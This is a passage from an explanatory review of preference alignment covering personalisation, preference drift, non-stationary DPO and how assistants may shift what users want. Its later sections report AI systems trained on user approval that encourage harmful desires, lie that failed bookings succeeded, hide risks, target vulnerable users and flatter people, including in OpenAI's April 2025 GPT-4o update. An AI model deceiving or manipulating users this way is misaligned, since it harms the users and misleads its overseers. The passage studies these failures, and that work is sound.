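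Response length explains more of the gap between the models. The prompted model's first responses averaged 262 characters, the generic model's 306 and the fine-tuned models' 355, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a response being picked by about 1.6. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in picks and rankings was no longer significant, and the pooled model's advantage shrank considerably. The personalised model kept a significant lead over the generic one, so its vectors had probably captured something besides a preference for longer answers. The fine-tuned models were also somewhat more sycophantic, which participants tended to reward.

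The design may understate what personalisation can do. An 8-billion-parameter model is small, and PRISM contains only about five conversations per person. All four models were told to keep answers to around 50 words, which leaves little room to adapt an explanation to its reader. The pooled model may also have been partly personalised, because it was trained on these participants' own choices and could link topics to the preferences of people who raise them. Kirk and colleagues didn't optimise their prompts, and they note that prompting probably works better with frontier models. The results are therefore only weak evidence against the memory features of current assistants, but they are better evidence that a small developer with a few comparisons per person should start by pooling everyone's comparisons.

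### How far simulated users fell short

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models. The table compares its rankings with the participant's. The column for people shows how well participants' rankings matched their own ratings of the same conversations.

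| | People | GPT-4o, reading real conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same favourite (chance is 25%) | 68.8% | 40.1% | 32.3% |
| Agreement between full rankings (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| First-listed model came top | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last-listed model came top | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models much as people did. Their ranking matched people's exactly when they held their own conversations, and swapped only the top two models when they read real ones. Their average scores correlated with people's at 0.98 or above, though a high correlation is easy to get with only four models.

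Simulated users' conversations also differed from people's. Simulated users drifted towards stock debates such as universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. People's messages averaged 7.3 on a ten-point scale of naturalness, and simulated users' averaged 2.3. Simulated users also varied much less from one another than people did, and the gap was widest when the topic was emotional wellbeing.

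These results cast doubt on studies that use simulated users to show that a model suits individuals. Li and colleagues' simulated participants preferred P-DPO to ordinary DPO in 62 to 66% of cases. Judging by first picks in PRISM-X, real participants would choose the personalised model over the pooled one about 53% of the time. The two tests differ in other ways, including how ties were counted, so simulation may not explain the whole gap. But a simulator that identifies a person's favourite 32% of the time, against 25% by chance, can't reliably detect a small benefit from adapting to that person.

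The same doubt applies to parts of the evidence for MaxMin-RLHF and groupwise learning, which came from language models simulating people. Simulation is still useful for finding large differences between models cheaply, especially if researchers shuffle the order in which the simulator sees the models' responses. The fine-tuned simulator that Suh and colleagues used to train assistants suggests that better simulators may narrow the gap between simulated and real people. Researchers would still need to check them against the choices of the individuals they represent.

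### Where personalisation should stop

Privacy is one reason to limit personalisation, and the risk depends on the method. A user can read a text profile and delete it. A learned vector might encode a person's politics or health without anyone being able to tell by inspecting it. Deleting the vector also doesn't remove what the language model learned from the user's comparisons during joint training. The mix of shared rewards is better in this respect, because a new user's choices affect only that user's weights, so deleting both removes everything.

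People also care about how a system learns their preferences. On average, PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods that use deliberate feedback, such as ratings and stated preferences, at 74 out of 100. They rated methods that infer preferences without asking at 52. Participants considered chat history useful but were less comfortable with it and felt it gave them less control. These results favour learning from ratings over learning from conversations, even if the conversations contain more information.

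Personalisation may also narrow what people encounter. Suppose a resident who opposes car-free streets rejects every answer that presents the other side. A personalised model will learn to leave that side out, and the resident will have fewer chances to reconsider. Kirk and colleagues warn of this, but their experiment didn't measure it, so the size of the risk is unknown. Narrowing also happens without personalisation, since people already choose newspapers that agree with them and a single model for everyone can hide minority views.

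A developer could let users set tone, length and difficulty while keeping the facts and main counterarguments the same for everyone. This is a reasonable default, but these settings can also affect which facts the model includes. If the traveller in Madrid has asked for short answers, the model may leave out the warning about a 35-minute connection.

The case for limiting how far a model adapts to a user is clearest when a request would harm someone else. A user's comparisons record what that user likes, and they leave out the preferences of a neighbour the user wants to harass. Giving harm a fixed weight in everyone's reward doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a harassing message scores 3 points higher than a refusal on what the user wants and 5 points lower on avoiding harm. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the message still scores 0.6 higher overall. A rule that excludes harmful responses before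 the personal reward ranks the rest avoids this problem, but only for the responses it recognises as harmful. Wang and colleagues warn that a reward model that misses harmful content could lead the trained model to produce it.

A rule that is too broad will stop the model from answering a nurse who has a good reason to ask about dangerous doses. Personal weights can't determine how broad the rule should be, so developers still need one of the methods for choosing a single policy for many people.

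Limiting personalization to protect privacy may make little difference to users at present. In PRISM-X, pooled training delivered most of the benefit without storing anything about the person asking. That could change if larger models with more data per person gain much more from adapting to the individual.

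## Preferences that change over time

Premise 5 of the standard argument is that preferences don't change after developers record them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists several reasons values change, including cultural drift, new generations and abrupt changes in people's circumstances. When values change, a fixed dataset goes out of date, and developers can't detect this from the training loss.

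Suppose people compare detailed and short answers to the same questions. They choose the detailed answer 70% of the time in the first year and 50% of the time two years later. A change in people's preferences would explain the drop, but three other explanations fit the pooled figures equally well.

### Four explanations for one shift

| Explanation | What happened | What would show it | What the developer should do |
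|---|---|---|---|
| People changed their minds | 20 in every 100 people switched to short answers | The same people judge the same pairs differently, and keep to their new choice | Rely more on recent comparisons |
| The population changed | Newcomers now make half the comparisons and choose short answers 70% of the time | Earlier raters choose as before, and newcomers differ from the start | Decide how much each group should count |
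| The situation changed | Everyone wants detail at a computer and brevity on a phone, and phone use rose from 30% to 50% | The choices on each device haven't changed | Keep all the data and take the device into account |
| The answers are noisy | Everyone now clicks at random | People contradict themselves within a single session | Keep the old data and collect better new data |

The figures can help rule out noise, because random choices can move a split towards 50 to 50 but not past it. If half the people chose at random, the detailed answer's share would fall from 70% to 60%, and if everybody did, it would fall to 50%. A fall to 40% would therefore need another explanation. Small samples can also mislead. If the true share is still 70%, there is about a 5% chance that the detailed answer will win no more than half of 20 comparisons.

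To separate all four explanations, a developer needs dated comparisons, a record of who made each one and in what situation, and some pairs that the same people judge again, both within a session and months later. Surveys that question different people each time are not enough. *Dynamic modeling of the Italians' attitude towards Covid-19* (2021), for example, uses 37 survey waves with new respondents in each, so its data can show how average attitudes changed but not how any individual's did.

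Following the same people over time can also mislead, because some of them drop out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports yearly interviews about AI in museums with a panel that shrank from 23 people in 2023 to 19 in 2026. Both collection researchers left, including one who had strongly resisted AI, so the panel could seem less opposed to AI even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind. The yearly interviews may also have made participants think more about AI. *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* (2013) analyses one remedy for dropout, which is to add a new sample of people at later waves and use it to correct for those who left.

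### Judging the same things again

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes that users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed. Voters didn't know which models had written the answers, and could pick either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

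Individual voters and the makeup of the voting population both seem to have changed. The share rose by 1.90 points a month among returning voters, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so some "returning voters" may be different people sharing a connection. The rise held after adjustments for the prompts' language, content and difficulty, which makes a change of situation a less likely explanation.

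But voters' choices between the two answers were stable in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Rising standards should therefore do little harm to methods such as DPO that learn from comparisons. They are a bigger problem for KTO, which learns from judgements of single responses as good or bad, because an answer that people called good in 2023 might count as bad a year later. Developers can correct for this by having people judge some of the same answers in every period. When Chen and colleagues corrected for each month's harshness, which they estimated from votes on other models, the average rise for a given model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

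A change of mind is hard to tell from noise. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including the same six scenarios shown twice. On average, participants changed their answers to these scenarios between 6 and 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

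The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models from two sessions tended to agree less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Constant noise would make the models disagree, but it wouldn't make the disagreement grow over time, so some people had probably changed how they decided.

Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Developers should trust the early choices if participants were getting tired, but the later ones if participants were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, and need to ask people for their reasons.

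### How much preferences move

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In seven surveys about two weeks apart, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those for spicy food or risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect. At the next survey, they reported whether the experience had happened and rated those six preferences again.

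Between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points for 17.5% (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%) of the 470 events that had happened or were under way. This share depends heavily on the threshold. It is 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four.

Some of these changes in ratings would have happened without the event, because people don't rate the same thing identically twice. The estimate leaves out events that participants cancelled or delayed, although these could have shown how often ratings change without the event. The sample is also unusual, because all but one of the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

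Kirk and colleagues found that preferences were much more stable among the PRISM participants who returned after about 22 months. Of these, 92% said that their 2023 statements about AI still reflected their preferences, although the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When the researchers grouped the wishes in these statements by topic, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants.

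The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. Li's participants chose an upcoming event and the preferences they thought it might change, which makes change more likely to appear. PRISM participants judged a general statement, and someone can go on wanting honest, useful answers while wanting different advice about food or work. PRISM participants also saw their earlier words before answering, which makes agreement easy, whereas Li's participants gave new ratings. Even so, 47% of the PRISM participants edited their statements, so answering "still reflects my preferences" didn't mean nothing had changed.

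A developer can therefore probably keep using two-year-old data on how people want an assistant to behave in general, but the information an assistant stores about one person's tastes and circumstances may go out of date within weeks.

### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Ordinary DPO treats a comparison from two years ago and one from yesterday as equally good evidence. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, change this by letting the reward in the Bradley–Terry model depend on time:

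$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,t) - r(x,y_2,t)\big)$$

The aim is to learn the reward at the present time, *T*. Their method, non-stationary DPO, uses all the comparisons but multiplies each one's loss by a weight that shrinks with its age:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(\beta h_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time step at which someone made comparison *i*, $h_i$ is the DPO margin defined earlier, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons, from step *T* − 1, have a weight of 1. At γ = 0.95, a comparison made 20 steps earlier has a weight of 0.36, and one made 60 steps earlier has 0.05. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

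A small γ removes stale data but leaves little to learn from. Suppose a dataset covers 100 steps with one comparison of the detailed and short answers in each, and the share of people who prefer the detailed answer dropped suddenly from 70% to 50% for the last 20 steps. The table shows the share that the weighted data would give on average, and the typical random error around it:

| γ | Average estimate (true share now 50%) | Typical random error |
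|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 66% | 5 points |
| 0.99 | 64% | 5 points |
| 0.95 | 57% | 8 points |
| 0.8 | 50% | 17 points |

At γ = 0.8, the estimate is right on average but so noisy that a single dataset could easily give 35% or 65%. Of these four values, 0.95 gives the smallest overall error. With 100 comparisons per step instead of one, the random errors would be a tenth as large and 0.8 would be best.

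Son and colleagues prove a bound on regret, measured against the best policy for the present. With a suitable γ, the bound grows with the square root of the total drift and shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard methods for unchanging preferences need four times as many. The proof covers policies that are linear in fixed features, and it requires some data from every time step. Setting γ to the theorem's value requires an upper limit on the total drift, which developers would rarely know.

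Non-stationary DPO was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with simulated preference drift. In one dataset, the labels moved gradually from Americans' survey opinions to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO correctly predicted more than 60% of the current preferences on new questions, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt hardly helped ordinary DPO.

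In other tests, the labels came from one reward model up to a certain step and from a different one after it. The advantage reached about 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences. In one set of tests, the two methods did about equally well when the switch reversed no more than 70% of the preferences. They also did about equally well when nothing changed.

These results show that the method can follow a large shift in known data, but the drift was much stronger than the human studies suggest. In one set of experiments, Son and colleagues also calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer wouldn't normally know. A simpler alternative is to discard all data older than a fixed window. In their small synthetic test, this worked about as well as non-stationary DPO when the window was right, but a bad choice of window hurt it more than a bad choice of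 γ hurt non-stationary DPO.

Weighting comparisons by age also helps only if newer ones are better evidence, which is true under only some of the four explanations. If people want different holiday advice in summer and winter, last December's comparisons are a better guide to this December than last month's. If recent raters were careless, giving their choices more weight makes the model worse. Keswani and colleagues similarly recommend reweighting for real changes of mind and noise-resistant training for random ones.

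### Updating without forgetting

A developer can keep training the current model as new comparisons arrive instead of retraining from scratch, but the model may lose preferences it learned earlier, including ones people still hold. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* by running DPO twice on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each time for a different quality. They counted how often the trained model favoured the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no progress.

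After training on helpfulness, the model scored 66.1% on helpfulness comparisons. Further training on harmlessness lowered that score to 55.4%, erasing most of the gain. When the training order was reversed, the harmlessness score fell less, from 67.0% to 61.4%. On another dataset, where the safety comparisons gave a much stronger signal, the harmlessness score stayed at about 96% after training on helpfulness.

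The loss didn't seem to come from a direct conflict, because the updates for the second quality were almost at right angles to those for the first rather than opposed to them. Bhandari and colleagues suspect the cause was indirect drift in the network or an imbalance between strong and weak signals. Their experiment added a new quality instead of reversing an old preference, so it measures the side effects of updating more than the model's ability to follow a change of mind.

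Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference model. The KL penalty therefore limits only the latest change, and many small updates can take the model far from where it started. Testing every update against the original model, as these researchers did, would reveal this drift.

*LifeAlign* (2025) reduces forgetting by concentrating training on new or uncertain preferences and protecting established ones. It also reuses earlier examples, which creates a privacy problem if the examples come from users. A version that doesn't need them is a goal for future work. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) reduces the computation needed to update a reward model during deployment. This lets a developer update the model sooner when preferences change, but the developer still has to decide how quickly old comparisons should lose their influence.

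A model may be able to adapt to some preference changes without retraining. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on opposite answers to the same dilemma, such as a cautious and a risky choice, each labelled with the preference it reflects. On questions with a single best choice, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on only one side chose correctly 85% of the time when told to favour that side and 35% when told to favour the other. Paired training raised these figures to 88% and 82%. A little of the user's history can then steer the model towards either preference. In these tests, however, the model was told which preference to follow, while a real assistant has to notice that the preference has changed.

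### Noticing a change in a long conversation

HorizonBench tests whether models detect changes in a user's preferences. Real conversations aren't labeled with when those changes happened, so Li and colleagues used simulated conversations. A program first generated a timeline of a user's preferences over six months, and language models then wrote conversations to match. A life event had a 15% chance of changing several preferences, a setting based on the human study. The user mentions the event but doesn't say what the new preferences are, although later conversations sometimes reflect them.

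In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes comforting stories. After later events in her life, she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the model has to choose among five replies. One tells a story, one gives three steps for the next day, and the other three use styles that match neither preference.

The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, whose histories average 163,000 tokens. The preference has changed in 59% of the questions. The 25 models scored 26.3% on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

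All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was 2.7 percentage points. They answered only 27.9% of the questions about unchanged preferences correctly. Most of their difficulty is therefore in identifying and applying a preference, whether or not it has changed.

When models chose a wrong reply, they picked the outdated one more often than the others. It accounted for 29.2% of errors on average, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. This excess came almost entirely from the histories written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. For histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which make up 77% of the questions, it was 25.7% and 24.6%, close to the even share. The small gap in accuracy appeared with histories from all three, so it is the more consistent sign that models fail to update.

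### What the filter does to the scores

The scores are low partly because of how the questions were selected. Each candidate question was given to five models without the conversation history and kept only if all five answered incorrectly. This filter removes questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, but also many that a model could answer by choosing the most generally appealing reply. Only 9.4% of the candidates passed, compared with the 33% expected if the five models had guessed independently.

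In the questions that remain, the reply that most models tend to pick is usually wrong. A model that ignores the history and picks that reply will do worse than chance, which explains how GPT-5 could score 15.4% even on unchanged preferences. When the researchers instead kept questions that at least three of the five models missed, average accuracy was 11.9 points higher. The 52.8% therefore measures accuracy on deliberately hard questions, not how often an assistant can identify what its user wants. The filter doesn't seem to be the reason models choose the outdated reply, which accounted for 54.3% of errors under the looser rule.

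The questions seem to be answerable. For each of 60 questions, three people who knew the earlier preference read the user's side of the life-event conversation, and a majority inferred the intended new preference for 87% of the questions. Their task was easier than the models', because they didn't have to find the event in a long history or match a preference to a reply.

### One sentence about the change

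To separate finding the evidence from understanding it, Li and colleagues gave two newer models 200 questions about changed preferences with different amounts of help:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
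| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help, so the length of the history wasn't the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the preference worked almost as well, which suggests that the models weren't just matching words. But GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong when given the user's current preference, so it also had trouble recognising which reply fitted it.

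Better search is unlikely to solve the problem. A standard keyword search found the life-event conversation for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% expected from picking the same number of passages at random. Someone who mentions becoming a chief executive doesn't say in the same conversation how they like their advice, so a search for advice preferences misses that conversation.

In the human study, 82.5% of events didn't produce a shift of the size the researchers counted, so an assistant also shouldn't assume that every major event changes a person's preferences. It could ask instead. By the earlier rule for clarifying questions, if there is a 17.5% chance that the remembered preference is wrong and the user's reply would settle it, asking is worthwhile when the question itself lowers the user's utility by less than 0.175. That would favour a quick question before planning a week of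 meals, but not before suggesting a snack.

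## Models that change what people prefer

A breakup or a new job can change what someone wants from an assistant, and so can the assistant itself. Premise 6 of the standard argument is that the model does not change what people want. If it does, a developer who sees approval rise can't tell whether the model is doing more of what people want or has changed what they want.

### Rewards that depend on who is judging

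Reinforcement learning normally assumes a fixed reward function. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues let the reward function vary with the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action *a* in situation *s*, the rule

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

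gives the probability of each possible next situation and next cognitive state. Every cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$, so the same action can get a high score from a person in one state and a low score from the same person in another.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but seeing them turns him into a believer who wants more. If the system stops showing them, he becomes a sceptic again.

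| Action | Score from Bob the sceptic | Score from Bob the believer |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Suppose the system maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives each action when the system takes it. Over *H* steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), and doing nothing earns 10*H*. Over two steps, showing the theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he would have objected at the start.

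This doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the person's long-run average score can be higher after it than it could ever be without it.

One could object to adding up the scores at all, because the total treats the sceptic's −100 and the believer's 100 as if they were on the same scale. That is as hard to justify as comparing utilities between two people.

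### Holding people to their earlier preferences

A developer could instead score every action by the preferences Bob had at the start. The system would then gain nothing from converting a sceptic. But if Bob was already a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and, if he loses interest, convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, because the system will have kept him a believer who asks for more.

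Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that acts on this preference will push him into poetry. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps him at it because his earlier self approves.

It isn't always clear, however, that a person's earlier preferences should give way to their later ones. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. The assistant must either override her present decision or abandon the commitment she asked it to enforce. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might do worse than either by soothing her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt.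 She would then be satisfied with an outcome that might have horrified her earlier self.

Parfit discussed a similar request in 1984. A young Russian nobleman plans to give his future inheritance to the peasants, but fears that he will lose his ideals as he ages. He signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. When he does ask, she may feel that she made the promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it. This reasoning is more convincing for a lifelong ideal than for Alice's diet, since few people would say that wanting a burger has made her someone else.

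### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ in whose judgement they are based on. The table shows how each objective would affect Bob, who starts as a sceptic, and Derek.

| Whose judgement counts | Objective | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier self | Initial reward | Left alone | Made a poet | Locks in a bad starting point |
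| The present self, over many steps | Real-time reward | Converted | Left alone | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| The present self, one step at a time | Myopic reward | Left alone | Made a poet | Ignores later costs |
| The present self, with no influence allowed | Constrained real-time reward | Left alone | Left alone | Permits little besides inaction |
| The later self | Final reward | Converted | Made a poet | Ignores all earlier objections |
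| The self that would have existed without the system | Natural shifts reward | Left alone | Made a poet | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| One self that the developer selects | Privileged reward | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | The developer has to know which self is right |
| Every self the person could become | ParetoUD | Left alone | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

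People often judge best in hindsight, which is a reason to follow the later self. But a model with this objective converts Bob even with a horizon of one step, because the believer gives the conspiracy theory 100 and the sceptic gives inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF similar to this objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have affected their judgement.

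ParetoUD (Pareto unambiguous desirability) allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under the reward function of every self the person could become. This rules out the conspiracy theories, because they score worse than doing nothing under the sceptic's reward function. Among the allowed policies, the system chooses one that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Doing nothing is always allowed, but when a person's possible selves disagree strongly, it may be the only policy that is.

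Inaction is not always right either. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but after exercising she is glad she did it and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her case the same mathematical structure and scores as Bob's. A rule based only on those scores therefore can't support both nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone. To get both results, the developer has to add a judgement about exercise and conspiracy theories, or more information about how each affects a person.

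### Shortening the planning horizon

A developer who can't decide which self's preferences to follow might try to remove the reward for influencing people by shortening the system's planning horizon. This prevents some kinds of influence. A system trained only on the next reply can't learn a plan that takes weeks, and its training doesn't reward accepting an early loss for a later gain. With a horizon of one or two steps, the system that maximises Bob's real-time scores doesn't influence him.

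But optimizing over a short horizon also misses the later harms of influence. Clickbait attracts users at first and then leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A system optimized only for the next step will always choose clickbait, while one optimized over a longer horizon will learn to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The methods proposed for premise 3 can make premise 6 harder to satisfy. If a system such as CollabLLM is rewarded for the user's approval later in the conversation, it can learn to change what the user approves of.

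### When influence is legitimate

Teachers, doctors and friends also change what people want, often for the better. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, and that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They would let a system pursue a person's wellbeing only within limits on how it may change that person, and propose five:

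- **Inner coherence:** The system should not create lasting conflict between someone's momentary wants and their goals, commitments or values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** Looking back, the person should not wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline, such as lessons from a human tutor.
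- **Epistemic integrity:** Factual errors that shape the person's preferences should not grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, while a nudge to exercise need not give Diana any. Reflective endorsement doesn't distinguish them, because Bob endorses his conversion once he believes the theories. Reflective endorsement therefore has the same weakness as following the later self, and is useful only alongside the other limits.

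Bounded influence depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a system's effects with those of no intervention is a poor test when someone is already heading towards addiction or violence, because helping them may require a large change. They also leave open how to measure each limit and how strict to make it, and they haven't trained a model this way. For now, the five limits are better suited to reviewing a system's effects than to training it automatically.

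### What approval teaches a model

These examples show what could go wrong. Showing that it does happen requires evidence that training on approval encourages models to influence people, and that models change what real people prefer. So far, the evidence for each has come from different studies.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers used KTO to train the model on the ratings, then repeated the process. The original model rarely behaved badly, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

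| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To say the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
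| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model could also target particular users. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users harmful encouragement and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. Paid raters are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only what works on raters in general, but users' own messages can reveal much more about them.

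The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often hardly changed.

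These are all changes in the model's behaviour. No real person took part, so the experiment can't show that anyone's preferences changed. In the therapy conversations, the simulated users wanted encouragement from the start, and the model learned to supply it. The conversations with undecided users come closer to premise 6, because the model's advice changed what those users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic, since the harmful choice always led to a good experience.

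### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with a model in public use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

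OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early account of the causes. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but it did well on OpenAI's other tests, and OpenAI released it mainly because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

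Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This fits the clickbait example.

The incident shows that users outside the laboratory can rate a worse model more highly, although OpenAI couldn't say how much their ratings contributed to the change in the model's behaviour. The incident is evidence of how the model behaved and what users already liked. PRISM-X participants also tended to reward sycophancy. OpenAI did not report measuring whether the update changed what its users wanted.

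### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophantic AI affects people. They instructed GPT-4o to act either as a sycophantic assistant, which affirmed users' views, or as a neutral one, which presented several perspectives. Some of their five experiments also included an assistant that challenged users.

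In the longest experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with one of these assistants 12 times over three weeks or used no assistant. Afterward, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The difference was a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.20), so an average member of the sycophantic group was less satisfied than about 58% of the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (*d* = −0.03).

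People's judgements of human contact changed, but the study detected no change in their behaviour. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, so the difference is probably an effect of sycophancy. However, the difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory before the study began. The comparison is between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show that using an assistant is worse than using none.

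The sycophantic group was also more inclined to seek advice from its assistant. The gap between how inclined people were to ask close friends and family and how inclined they were to ask the AI was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19). This is weaker evidence of a changed preference, because each group rated a different assistant and the difference appeared early. People may simply have liked the sycophantic assistant more from the start.

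Another experiment supports that explanation. When 500 people talked briefly with all three assistants without knowing which was which, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People already had this preference, and training on their approval would reinforce it.

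In a third experiment, 592 people had a single conversation about a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant, then imagined discussing the problem with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to be understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26). The researchers didn't study the conversations these people later had.

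### Choosing AI over people for emotional support

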